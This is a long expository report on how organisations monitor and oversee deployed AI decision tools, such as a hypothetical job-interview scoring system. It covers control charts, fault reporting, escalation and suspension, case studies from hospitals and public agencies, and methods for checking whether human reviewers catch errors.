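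The technician should investigate after an alarm, a cluster of similar reports, a single very serious case, or any known change such as a software update or a new recording app. He would first check that the log is correct, then find out when the change began and whom it affects, and finally read some files. This last step is hard. The challenge that sources in the 2026 review mention most often is tracing a problem to its cause when data, model and software all depend on one another.

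### A weekly check of random cases

Supervisors can easily track inputs and outputs, but they have to recheck cases to measure directly how many are wrong. They can then use a *control chart* to detect when the number of errors is higher than chance would explain. Factories have used such charts since the 1920s. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) applies the same family of methods to a model that predicts blood culture results for emergency patients.

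Suppose the interview system scores 1,000 applicants a week, and 5 percent of the transcripts contain a mistake that changes the meaning of an answer. Each week the technician has reviewers compare 100 randomly chosen transcripts with their recordings. He expects five errors, but chance alone will give him three in some weeks and eight in others. The usual alarm limit is three standard deviations above the expected number:

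limit = np + 3 × √[np(1 − p)]

Here n is the number of cases rechecked and p is the normal error rate. With 100 cases, the limit is 5 + 3 × 2.18, or about 11.5, so 12 or more errors set off the alarm. When the system is working normally, that happens in about 0.4 percent of weeks, or about once every four and a half years.

Now the error rate doubles to 10 percent. The technician can expect ten errors a week, which is still below the limit. The chance of an alarm in any one week is about 30 percent, so the fault takes about three and a half weeks on average to show up on the chart. There is a 6 percent chance that it will go undetected for more than eight weeks.

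If reviewers check 400 cases a week, the limit rises to 34 errors, but the expected number under the fault rises to 40. The weekly chance of an alarm is then about 86 percent.

| | 100 rechecks a week | 400 rechecks a week |
|---|---|---|
| Errors expected in a normal week | 5 | 20 |
| Errors that set off the alarm | 12 | 34 |
| Time between false alarms | About 4½ years | About 9 years |
| Weekly chance of an alarm at a 10% error rate | 30% | 86% |
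| Average time to detection | 3.4 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| Extra faulty transcripts before detection | About 170 | About 60 |
| Reviewing time, at 15 minutes a case | 25 hours a week | 100 hours a week |

The fault adds 50 faulty transcripts a week, and about 110 fewer applicants get one if the employer uses the larger sample. But the employer has to pay for 75 more hours of reviewing every week, including weeks when nothing is wrong. If such a fault occurs once a year, that is about 35 hours of reviewing for each faulty transcript prevented. The larger sample looks better if reviewers finish before the rejections go out, because managers can then also correct the 15 additional ordinary errors that reviewers find each week.

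The technician can keep most of the detection speed with much less work by checking in two steps. Reviewers start with 100 cases and check another 300 only if they find nine or more errors. The alarm goes off if the total reaches 34 errors. When the error rate is normal, they need the second step in about 6 percent of weeks, so they average 119 rechecks a week, or about 30 hours. After the error rate doubles, the chance of an alarm each week is about 63 percent, and detection takes about a week and a half.

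Checking less often can do applicants much more harm. Five radiology societies recommend in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024) that hospitals re-evaluate their AI models at least once a year, and add that continuous monitoring has significant advantages where possible. If the employer checked the interview system only once a year, a fault that began at a random time would last six months on average and spoil about 1,300 more transcripts.

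The chart is also much worse at detecting small changes. If the error rate rises from 5 to 7 percent, the chance of an alarm in any week with 100 rechecks is only about 5 percent, and detection takes 21 weeks on average. Because the chart compares the system only with its own past, a stable error rate of 5 percent sets off no alarm, even if that rate is unacceptable.

### One fault, fifty managers

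Reports from local users can reveal some faults that are too small to show on the chart. Suppose 50 managers each review 20 of the 1,000 weekly applicants. After an update, the transcriber cuts off the ends of answers recorded on one model of phone. Two percent of applicants use that phone, so 20 transcripts a week are incomplete.

In a typical week, 33 of the managers see no affected applicant, 14 see one, and three see two or more. A manager who finds one incomplete transcript among 20 can easily assume that the applicant ran out of time or the connection failed. She sets the score aside and watches the recording. She has handled the case well, but the next applicant with the same phone will probably go to another manager, who will also think the problem is isolated.

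If managers report only a quarter of these cases, the technician still receives five reports in the first week. If he normally gets one report of an incomplete transcript every two weeks, five in one week would occur by chance about once in 6,000 weeks, so he has good reason to investigate at once. The random rechecks would take 21 weeks to detect this fault, because it raises the overall error rate from 5 to just 7 percent.

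The technician will see the pattern only if the reports reach the same place and describe the fault in comparable terms. One manager may write "transcript incomplete", another "applicant stopped mid-sentence" and a third "bad connection". A report form that automatically attaches the phone model and software version would show what the three cases have in common. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example, system-level overseers should respond when controllers in different sectors run into similar problems.

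The number of reports is a poor guide to how common a fault is, because it also depends on how many cases managers see, how busy they are and whether they think reporting is worthwhile. Reports may double after a training session although the system hasn't changed, and an office that sends none may have given up on reporting. Managers also report only what they recognise as wrong, so an answer that is cut off will be reported more often than one that says "left" instead of "led". The technician therefore also needs the random rechecks to estimate how many applicants the fault affects.

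People outside the organisation can also find faults together. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues summarises a talk by Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University on how ordinary users investigate and document algorithmic failures. According to Eslami, these users uncover harms to marginalised communities that formal audits often miss. She presented WeAudit, a platform that lets many people take part in an audit. Rejected applicants rarely have such a platform. Each of them sees a single odd result, as a manager does, but may not have access to the transcript that the manager can read.

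### A risk score for American veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs to estimate how likely each patient is to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. It ranks more than five million veterans, and several of the agency's offices treat the top 10 percent as high-risk. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied how the algorithm performed on 27.8 million yearly records from 7.2 million veterans.

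| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans who entered hospital or died within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| High-risk veterans who did so | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Other veterans whom the algorithm wrongly rated high-risk | 8.5% | 8.8% |

The small change in the last row amounts to about 18,300 additional false positives among more than five million people. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift from 2016 to 2018. The share of high-risk veterans who entered hospital or died then fell to 15.7 percent for the scores from 2019 and to 14.3 percent for those from 2020. The 2019 drop accounts for about two-thirds of the total decline.

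No clinician could have noticed this from their own patients. A clinician with 50 high-risk patients would have seen about nine of them enter hospital or die in the first period and about seven in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Monitoring the outputs would not have revealed the problem either. The algorithm ranks patients against each other, so by design it rates 10 percent of them high-risk every year. The average predicted risk was also the same in 2016 and 2020, at 3.7 percent. The problem was visible only in the outcomes, where the ratio of observed to expected fell from about 1.0 to 0.8, so by 2020 the algorithm was overestimating risk by about a quarter.

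Monitoring the inputs would have alerted supervisors, since 19 inputs had shifted markedly, including telephone consultations, office visits and hospital stays. But knowing which inputs had changed didn't help the researchers fix the algorithm. When they retrained it without the inputs they had linked to drift, its performance declined just as much.

Much of the fall from 18.3 to 14.3 percent happened because hospital stays and deaths became rarer while the algorithm kept rating a tenth of all veterans high-risk. Even if the algorithm had remained just as good at distinguishing patients who would be hospitalized or die from those who would not, the share would still have dropped to about 15 percent. A supervisor who retrained it might therefore achieve little. Rating fewer veterans high-risk would reduce the number of false positives, but it would also miss more of the patients who need help.

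The study is limited as evidence about a live system because the agency introduced this version in January 2019, so the earlier figures are a reconstruction. The researchers also recalculated every score, including those for patients in hospital, whom the live system skips. The results show that a supervisor with the outcome data could have found the drift, but not that anyone at the agency did so at the time.

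### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The veterans' agency learned within 90 days whether a prediction had come true, but the employer may wait a year for a new employee's first performance review. If the scoring module begins to undervalue good applicants in March, the employer can't learn this from those reviews until the following March, and by then it may have scored 50,000 more people.

The employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose it hires 50 people with high scores, and 45 of them do well. That 90 percent success rate doesn't show whether the system was right to reject the others. If the system started rejecting every applicant with a Portuguese accent, the 50 people hired might do just as well, leaving the success rate unchanged. The employer could invite a few low scorers, chosen at random, to in-person interviews. This takes interviewing time,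 but it is one of the few ways to find undeservedly low scores without relying on the system's own choices.

Hospitals' records of outcomes are also incomplete. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* evaluated two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one of which predicts whether patients will return to hospital after discharge. The evaluation used Vanderbilt's own records, so it may have missed patients who returned to a different hospital. If a competing hospital opened nearby and took some of the returning patients, the model would seem to overestimate risk even though just as many people were falling ill again.

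A successful response can also prevent the outcome that would have confirmed a warning. When a model warns that a patient is getting worse and a doctor prevents the decline, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. The model therefore appears less accurate as doctors respond better. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* gives ethical concerns and scarce resources as other reasons why hospitals often lack the true outcomes.

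Supervisors then fall back on substitutes, such as the model's confidence or how often it disagrees with a second model on the same task. Neither is safe to use alone, because a model can be confident and wrong, and two models trained on the same 1,000 applicants may make the same mistake. Naveed and colleagues list the reliability of such substitutes as an open problem in the field.

### What averages and logs leave out

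Random checks are a poor way to find rare errors, even serious ones. Suppose that once in 10,000 cases the interview system attaches one applicant's score to another's file. At 1,000 cases a week, this happens about every ten weeks. If the technician checks 100 random cases each week, he has a one in ten chance of catching each error, so he would find one about every two years. Even if reviewers find no swapped files in 300 random cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 percent, which is ten applicants a week. For errors this serious, he should investigate the first report instead of waiting for a pattern, and use an automatic test, such as comparing the name on each score with the name on the recording.

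An average can also hide a fault that affects only some cases. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026) notes that drift may reduce performance for everyone or only in certain subgroups. In the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, one participant said that a model worked very well on one group, but "when I try it for different sub-groups, then it's not working".

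Suppose the employer has ten offices with 100 applicants a week each, and one office installs bad microphones. The system's error rate there rises from 5 to 30 percent, but the company-wide rate rises only to 7.5 percent. If the technician rechecks 100 cases a week from across the company, the weekly chance of an alarm is about 7 percent. If he instead takes ten cases from each office and sets an alarm at four errors in any one office, the chance rises to about 35 percent with the same amount of reviewing, but he gets a false alarm about every two years instead of every four and a half. This works only for divisions he thought of in advance. If the fault affected one model of phone in all ten offices, splitting the sample by office wouldn't help.

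Some harms don't appear in any of the measures. For example, an applicant who stammers may give up when the recording app cuts her off after a pause. Because she never submits an interview, she has no score or transcript and isn't counted in the error rate. The figures might even improve as the applicants the system handles worst drop out. To detect this, the technician would have to count the people who start an interview but don't finish it, which he will do only if someone has told him that it happens.

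Finally, a log contains less than the local user knew. If a manager set aside a score of 38, the technician can't tell whether she did so because the transcript was garbled, because a fire alarm had interrupted the interview, or because she needed a Portuguese speaker for a new customer. Only the garbled transcript is evidence of a fault in the transcriber. A short field for her reason would help, though she may choose the first option on the list when she is busy. Keeping the recording would let the technician check for himself, but it would also mean storing more personal data about people who didn't get the job.

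### How much testing these methods have had

The statistics behind control charts are well established, but there is much less evidence that monitoring works in organisations. In their 2025 review of 136 academic and industry sources, Naveed and colleagues found that about 13 percent evaluated their methods in industry or with practitioners. Just over half used laboratory experiments, simulations or similar tests, and nearly a quarter proposed a solution without evaluating it.

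Coverage was also uneven. Many sources addressed accuracy and data drift, and a fair number addressed fairness, but only one measured effects on the business or on how people used the system. Nearly half of the sources offered monitoring methods that don't require known outcomes. These methods are useful to an employer who will never learn how rejected applicants would have done, but like all indirect measures, they can detect unimportant shifts and miss important declines.

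The 2026 review, which covers only systems in live use, reached a similar result. Of 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine reported an evaluation in live operation. Many of the 45 were websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. One company advertises that it has monitored more than ten billion outputs, which shows that customers use the product but not how many faults it found or missed.

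Existing evaluations mostly measure whether software detects a problem, and rarely what people do afterwards. Yet 30 of the 94 sources in the 2026 review mention organisational problems such as unclear responsibilities and missing skills, almost as many as the 31 that mention difficulty finding a cause. An alarm on the technician's dashboard does not protect applicants if he thinks the provider is dealing with it but the provider has never seen it.

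## Acting on a finding: overriding a decision, escalating it, or stopping the system

An overseer who finds a fault has to choose what to do about it. The hiring manager can act on one applicant's result, while the technician can act on the scoring system or on how managers use it.

| Action | Speed | Reach | Authority needed | Harm if it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Local user** | | | | |
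| Ignore the score | Minutes | One applicant | Discretion over the decision | A worse judgement replaces a sound score |
| Correct the transcript or score | Minutes | One applicant | Permission to edit the record | A false correction enters the log |
| Delay the decision | At once | One applicant | Control over the deadline | The applicant takes another job |
| **Supervisor** | | | | |
| Warn the users | Same day | Every manager who reads the warning | A channel to all managers | Managers distrust sound scores, or stop reading warnings |
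| Change a threshold | Hours | All later applicants | Control of the settings | One kind of error replaces another |
| Restrict the system to some cases | Hours or days | The excluded applicants | Control over where the employer uses the system | The rule excludes the wrong cases |
| Retrain or replace the model | Weeks or months | All later applicants, perhaps at every customer | Access to the model, which often only the provider has | New faults appear |
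| Suspend the system | Minutes | Everyone still waiting | Power to stop it | Hurried managers do worse than the system did |

A supervisor can act fastest with crude measures, such as stopping the scores, which doesn't require knowing the cause of the problem. More precise measures, such as retraining, take longer because someone must understand the cause and then test the new version. Gaube and colleagues note that in air traffic control, a changed system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it.

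Suspending the system also gives the employer's 50 managers 250 extra hours of work a week between them, if they spend 15 minutes on each of 1,000 applicants. If 7 percent of the system's scores are wrong and hurried managers would misjudge 10 percent of applicants, suspension adds 30 wrong decisions a week. It may still be the right choice if the system's errors fall mainly on one group.

Instead of stopping the system entirely, the technician could withhold scores only from recordings with a high word error rate. If those make up a fifth of the total, managers need 50 extra hours rather than 250. But this protects applicants only if he has identified the right cases, while a full stop protects them even if he hasn't.

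An overseer with the authority to act may still find an action infeasible. Gaube and colleagues list effort, cost, urgency, risk and how often the overseer has to intervene as possible reasons. For example, a manager with a free afternoon has time to listen to three 15-minute recordings but not 60, even if she is authorized to review them all.

### From one garbled transcript to reopened rejections

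Suppose a software update in March makes the transcriber worse at understanding non-native speakers, who are a fifth of the applicants. The share of their transcripts with a mistake that changes the meaning rises from 9 to 19 percent, while everyone else's stays at 4 percent. The overall rate rises from 5 to 7 percent, and the technician's weekly check takes 21 weeks on average to detect a rise that small.

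In June, 13 weeks after the update, a manager listens to the applicant with the Portuguese accent and notices that the transcript has turned "led the audit" into "left the audit". She settles the case by setting the score aside, assessing the applicant herself and inviting her. She then reports the error to the technician and the compliance officer on a form that includes the recording and the software version.

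The technician finds two similar reports, one about a Polish speaker and one about a Hindi speaker, so a single accent is unlikely to be the cause. The same day, he warns all the managers and asks them to hold back rejections of non-native speakers. Reviewers then spend about 100 hours comparing 200 of these speakers' transcripts from before the update with 200 from after it. They find 18 serious mistakes in the older set and 38 in the newer one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 250.

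He now suspends scoring, which the AI Act will require the employer to do once the Act's high-risk rules apply. The compliance officer judges whether the fault is also a fairness issue, and the provider restores the earlier transcriber. If the fault had been one that could injure someone, the technician should have stopped the system at the first report. Here, holding back the rejections protected most of the affected applicants during the investigation, with much less disruption than stopping the system would have caused.

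The repair helps later applicants but not those whom managers rejected between March and June. The technician can't reopen those cases himself because he isn't trained to judge applicants, so he has to pass the finding back to the managers.

About 2,600 non-native speakers applied in those 13 weeks. If managers rejected 2,000 of them, listening to all of the rejected applicants' recordings would take 500 hours. The technician could instead run the restored transcriber on the old recordings and send managers only the files where the text changes in a way that matters. If rejected applicants had faulty transcripts as often as other non-native speakers, managers would have about 200 files to review, which would take 50 hours.

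However, the cheaper search would miss about 180 faulty transcripts among the 2,000, because the restored transcriber still makes serious mistakes for 9 percent of non-native speakers. Those applicants lost out because of a weakness that predates the update. The employer would find them only by having people listen.

Neither search is possible if the employer deleted the recordings after each rejection. By the time a manager concludes that an applicant should have had an interview, someone else may already have the job. The employer can then offer an interview for the next vacancy or pay compensation. It also has to contact wrongly rejected applicants itself, since few of them will appeal.

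A quick correction can also come too late. The EDPS mentions systems that pick out people for arrest and search. An officer who releases a wrongly selected suspect has overridden the system, but the arrest has already happened.

### Two hospitals where reports led to action

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a reporting process at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group whose radiology department had put 17 of its own algorithms into use. One of them outlines arteries in the neck and brain on CT scans. It often produced no outline for certain scans, so imaging specialists had to draw one from scratch. These cases took a median of 44 minutes, compared with 19 when the AI's outline was available.

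The specialists filed error tickets, but each case looked unique. In the 2024 annual review, the monitoring team finally found that many failures had a common cause, a new type of scanner. Its images were often too large, or its slices too thin, for the algorithm. The team confirmed with the people concerned that keeping such images from the algorithm would hardly affect their work. It then changed the rules that route scans to exclude them and began work on a new model.

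The fault at Mayo was easy to notice because outlines were missing, and specialists did report it, but finding the pattern still took an annual review. A garbled transcript looks like an ordinary one, so an employer can expect fewer reports and more difficulty finding a pattern.

Mayo's supervisors also caught a mistake by a local user. One week, users accepted, rejected or sent back one algorithm's results far more often than usual. The team traced the jump to a new user who needed a different algorithm's results and was responding to both. The team explained the error, which the user had no obvious way of noticing alone, and improved its training material.

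During the first wave of Covid-19, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was producing alerts at levels that "felt untenable", according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital's committee for clinical AI switched the model off in April 2020, DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports.

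Each nurse could feel the increase in workload, so they didn't need to know which alerts were wrong. Switching the model off also had a smaller downside than one might expect. DHInsights cites a Michigan study of 2018 and 2019 data in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and rarely found one that staff hadn't already flagged.

### What makes an override real

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The operator needs a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's decisions, the agency to override them, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS also gives examples of how an organisation can appoint a reviewer without meeting these conditions.

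Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Unlike Ofqual's advisory group, the Polish advisers had formal authority to change a decision, but they often couldn't use it. They had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to override a category, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

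Staff can also have the power to act on a finding but a reason not to use it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued. The EDPS concludes that many processed notices without proper review. A group leader who measures only speed could create the same problem in hiring.

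An operator may also hesitate to override a system because she fears trouble if its recommendation turns out to be right, or because she feels unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data. The EDPS therefore wants organisations to ensure that operators face no explicit or implicit penalty for overriding, and to give them stable contracts, reasonable hours and enough time for review. In content moderation, by contrast, reviewers may have only seconds to judge a post.

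Training has to cover how the system works, how it fails and what operators should do when it fails. The EDPS recommends showing operators examples of failures, and cites research in which experiencing failures directly during training reduced automation bias. In the Basque Country, police and judges received risk scores for partner violence, but reportedly often had too little training to interpret them or decide how much weight to give them. A hiring manager in that position might notice the high word error rate and still not know whether to ignore the score, correct the transcript or call the technician.

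The EDPS suggests that operators might have to explain why they reject an output, which could work against its other suggestions. The explanation would help the technician, but a busy manager has a reason to accept a score if rejecting it means writing a paragraph instead of clicking once. The employer could let managers choose a reason from a short menu and also ask for reasons on a random sample of accepted scores.

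These cases show that an employer needs to look at targets, workloads and managers' reactions as well as the override button. Because the cases are a selection of known failures, they can't establish how often overrides fail or which remedy works best.

### What overseers wanted from their screens

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops with twelve computer scientists and psychologists, all with grading experience. They asked participants to check an AI system's marks and then design a better interface for doing so. Each participant had 20 minutes to check the marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer.

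Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later called this inefficient, and many found it frustrating or boring. One psychologist knew the job was to oversee the AI but said, "I reverted to old habits of grading exams". The printed answers looked just like the ones participants had graded before.

The researchers identified four needs from the discussions: a clear role, insight into what the AI does well and badly, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people and with the AI. Participants then drew interfaces on paper. Every group added ways to sort or group the answers so that overseers could focus on some of them. Some wanted to start where the AI was least confident, and one group looked for students who would fail because of an overly strict mark.

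For the hiring manager, a list of applicants just below the usual cutoff for an invitation could serve the same purpose. Goulas and colleagues found that teachers tend to leave an algorithm's harsh marks uncorrected, and such a list might also counter that tendency. Sorting by the system's confidence is riskier because it hides errors made with high confidence.

Two groups left out an "accept" button for each answer so that users wouldn't feel obliged to regrade every answer. One participant group preferred asking the AI to re-evaluate answers to changing marks directly, and Faas and colleagues suggest immediately showing how such a request changes the overall results. These ideas suit a supervisor better than a local user. The hiring manager has to decide about every applicant, and she would lose the direct override that the EDPS considers necessary if she could only ask the system to try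 again.

Another group invented a "Board of Shame" where overseers could share odd or funny answers. That name would be unacceptable where job applicants are involved, but a private board for strange transcripts might help managers notice that they are all seeing the same fault.

The workshops produced paper designs, and nobody tested whether they help people catch more errors. There were also few participants, all aged 20 to 32, and none had used AI for grading. The workshops are therefore weak evidence for any particular button or filter, though they are good evidence that experts asked to oversee a system can go back to doing their old job.

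### Air traffic control and radiology

Gaube and colleagues apply their framework to two workplaces that divide oversight very differently. In air traffic control, each controller has authority over one sector of airspace and hands aircraft over to the controllers of neighbouring sectors. AI tools predict flight paths, warn of collisions and suggest new routes. The controller can accept a suggestion, change it, reject it, or check with the pilot first.

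Her supervisor watches several sectors during the same shift. He can split a sector that becomes too busy and merge two quiet ones. Splitting a sector gives an overloaded controller more time to check each suggestion, without changing the AI. The employer also has this option if one hiring manager receives most of the applicants with poor recordings.

Air traffic controllers and their supervisors can each disable a malfunctioning tool, because aircraft in flight can't wait for a committee to decide. Many organisations have a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every plane safely. Engineers and developers look for longer-term causes afterwards.

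In the radiology example, an AI system checks head scans for bleeding and other urgent problems. A radiologist who disagrees with it changes the report for that patient, asks for a second opinion or hides the AI's output. Her decision leaves the system unchanged for other patients. Senior radiologists and safety staff review patterns weekly or monthly, or after an incident. A governance committee can then limit the AI to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor.

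The difference comes partly from the work itself. A plane that leaves one sector enters another within minutes, so controllers have to talk to each other. Patients' scans aren't connected in this way, so one radiologist can correct the same fault for weeks without learning that a colleague is correcting it too. Hiring is like radiology in this respect, so the employer has to arrange for managers to talk to each other.

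Gaube and colleagues name unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as a risk in air traffic control too, alongside heavy workloads. Both examples are experts' descriptions of how oversight should operate, not measurements of how well it works.

### Where the link breaks

Local users may fail to alert supervisors to a problem because they don't know what to report or how. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* and found that it was unclear what counted as an "AI adverse event" and how to escalate one. Hospitals have established procedures for reporting harm from drugs, but a radiologist who sees a wrong AI finding may not know whether it counts as an incident or a normal error. An employer could make this clear to its managers with a simple rule, such as reporting every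 transcript in which a mistake changes the meaning of an answer.

Even with a rule, each overseer may leave the work to the other. The manager assumes that the technician's dashboard would have shown a serious fault, and the technician assumes that managers would have complained about one. Suppose each, working alone, would catch a certain fault 60 percent of the time. If both keep up that effort and work independently, at least one will catch it 84 percent of the time. If each relaxes and catches it only 30 percent of the time, the combined figure falls to 51 percent, which is worse than one careful person working alone. To prevent this, the employer can set a deadline for each report and name one person who must answer it.

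Reporting also depends on people seeing a result. A radiologist told Chow and colleagues that users report more when they hear what happened to earlier reports, and that "otherwise it just fades off and they go back to their routine". When the team at Mayo resolves a problem, the person who filed the ticket is notified. Some hospitals in the interviews gave local AI leads time to review flagged cases and explain the errors to users. In the hiring example, a short reply telling the manager that her report led to the suspension would probably encourage more reporting than another reminder to use the form.

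*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers AI that would clear normal X-rays without a radiologist. It warns that relying on adverse event reports is probably not enough, because people seldom report problems with medical devices. Removing the radiologist would also end the usual audits of discrepancies, so the paper suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal.

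Finally, a supervisor may receive a good report but have no power to fix the fault. One radiologist in the interviews said the vendor had offered no advice on monitoring and hadn't set up a way to give feedback. Others described privacy rules that limited the data a hospital could send to a vendor. Most thought vendors and hospitals should share responsibility for monitoring, but sharing it helps only if they agree on who does what.

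*AI Supply Chains* (2025) explains why a customer sometimes can't work around a supplier's change. It treats an AI product as a chain of components that may belong to different organisations. It formally defines control as dispersed when a change to an earlier component can alter a later one's behaviour in a way that no adjustment to the later component can reverse. For example, if an updated transcriber cuts off the ends of answers, retraining the scoring module can't bring back the missing words.

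The technician can then warn managers, exclude the affected recordings or stop using the scores, but he can't fix the transcriber. Before it buys the system, the employer can ask for notice of updates, the right to return to an earlier version, and a deadline for answering fault reports. Without those terms, its strongest response to a bad update is to suspend scoring, and it can do that only if its managers have the time and skill to assess applicants themselves.

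## Checking whether case review works

Supervisors have to oversee both the AI and the local users' reviewing. The hiring managers may stop opening recordings while the transcriber works as well as ever, and a dashboard about the AI would not show it. In *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says that senior leaders, data scientists and oversight staff share responsibility with the system's user for keeping human input meaningful.

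The technician can count overrides and measure review times, but he needs experienced hiring managers to judge whether an override was right. The group leader who wants vacancies filled quickly is a poor choice to judge this, because careful review slows hiring.

### What the override rate shows

The *override rate* is the share of AI outputs that local users reject or change. It is easy to calculate if the log records what managers did with each score, but it is a poor measure of how well they review.

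Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong. One manager rejects 130 scores and catches 35 of the errors, as in the earlier signal detection example. Another rejects 130 scores at random and catches 6.5 errors on average, because 5 percent of all the scores are wrong. Both have an override rate of 13 percent. A perfect reviewer would reject only the 50 wrong scores, so her rate would be 5 percent.

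*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading rejection rates together with reviews of actual cases. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) says the UK regulator wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement alone isn't enough to flag a reviewer, because someone whose system is right 99 percent of the time should routinely agree with it.

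An overall rate can also hide which applicants get a real review. Employers told the ICO that their hiring managers looked at the scores and chose candidates by hand. But in *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that it often found evidence that managers were unlikely to review low scorers. In its case study, a manager looks properly at candidates the tool marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button.

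Suppose the manager overrides 130 of the 300 highest scores and none of the other 700. Her override rate is still 13 percent, but 700 people have had no meaningful review. The technician can detect this by calculating the rate separately for high and low scores.

Setting a target for the override rate would make the rate even less informative. If the employer expected every manager to reject at least 10 percent of scores, a manager who had fallen behind could reject a few at random to meet the target. The rate is more useful for spotting sudden changes, which give the technician a reason to look at some cases.

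### Better measures and their costs

To learn more, supervisors need evidence about which decisions were right, or at least about how managers reached them.

| Measure | Main cost | How it can mislead | Possible effect on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind second review of random cases | Experienced reviewers' time | Second reviewers make mistakes too, or share the first reviewer's bias | Managers play safe and decide as they think a colleague would |
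| Planted errors | Writing realistic cases, and reviewing them | People recognise the fakes, or look only for errors like them | Managers feel tricked, or hunt for tests instead of faults |
| Review time | Very little | A file can stay open while nobody reads it | Managers feel watched, and slow ones feel pressed to hurry |
| Comparison of manager and AI together with each alone | Assessing the same cases several times | People may take more care during a test | Managers lose time for real applicants |

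#### Blind second review

In a blind second review, an experienced manager assesses an applicant without seeing the score or the first manager's decision, so she can't defer to either. The technician then compares her assessment with both. His weekly random rechecks of transcripts can provide some of this evidence if he also looks up what the manager did with each faulty transcript.

Checking overrides is the quickest way to tell the careful manager from the random one. About 27 percent of the scores the careful manager rejected were wrong, compared with 5 percent for the random manager. In a sample of 50 rejected scores from each manager, second reviewers would find about 13 errors for the careful manager and two or three for the random one.

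Finding out how many errors a manager missed takes much more work, because those errors are scattered among the 870 scores she accepted. Suppose reviewers check all 130 rejected scores and 300 of the accepted ones, which takes about 108 hours at 15 minutes a case. The reviewers would expect to find five missed errors in the accepted sample. With so few, the manager's true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent.

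Second reviewers' own mistakes can badly distort the result. If they misjudge 5 percent of cases, they will wrongly report about 15 errors among the 300 accepted scores, in addition to the five real ones. Three-quarters of the manager's apparent misses would then be the second reviewers' mistakes. A third person should therefore settle each disagreement before anyone blames the manager. Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. At DUO, a second employee following the same work instructions might well have selected the same students.

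It is also hard to grade individual managers, because each one sees few wrong scores. A manager who reviews 20 applicants a week sees about one wrong score a week, or about 50 a year. The employer can learn more by pooling the managers' results and checking whether they miss more wrong scores late in the day or when the warning about poor audio is hard to see.

#### Planted errors

Supervisors can plant errors instead of searching for real ones, which are rare. They might take a recording from a volunteer, change "led" to "left" in the transcript, lower the score, and put the file in the manager's queue. Because they know the right answer, they can tell at once whether the manager catches the error. They must make sure that no planted error affects a real applicant.

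Airports have long tested baggage screeners with *threat image projection*, which inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners learn afterwards that the image was a test. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Planted targets can also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only one display in ten contained a T, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. The students found more of the ordinary Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

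In a second experiment with two targets, T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it was the one planted. An employer that plants only garbled transcripts may therefore train managers to find garbled transcripts but leave them no better at noticing an unfairly low score for someone with an unusual career. Their hit rate on the tests would then overstate how well they detect errors in general. Letters on a screen are also much simpler than job interviews, so the size of any benefit in hiring is unknown.

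Reviewers may also recognise when they are being tested. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 test images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65 percent of images with loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of those with a bag. Screeners at that airport caught 88 percent of the planted threats, but they may have caught some of them by noticing that the image looked fake.

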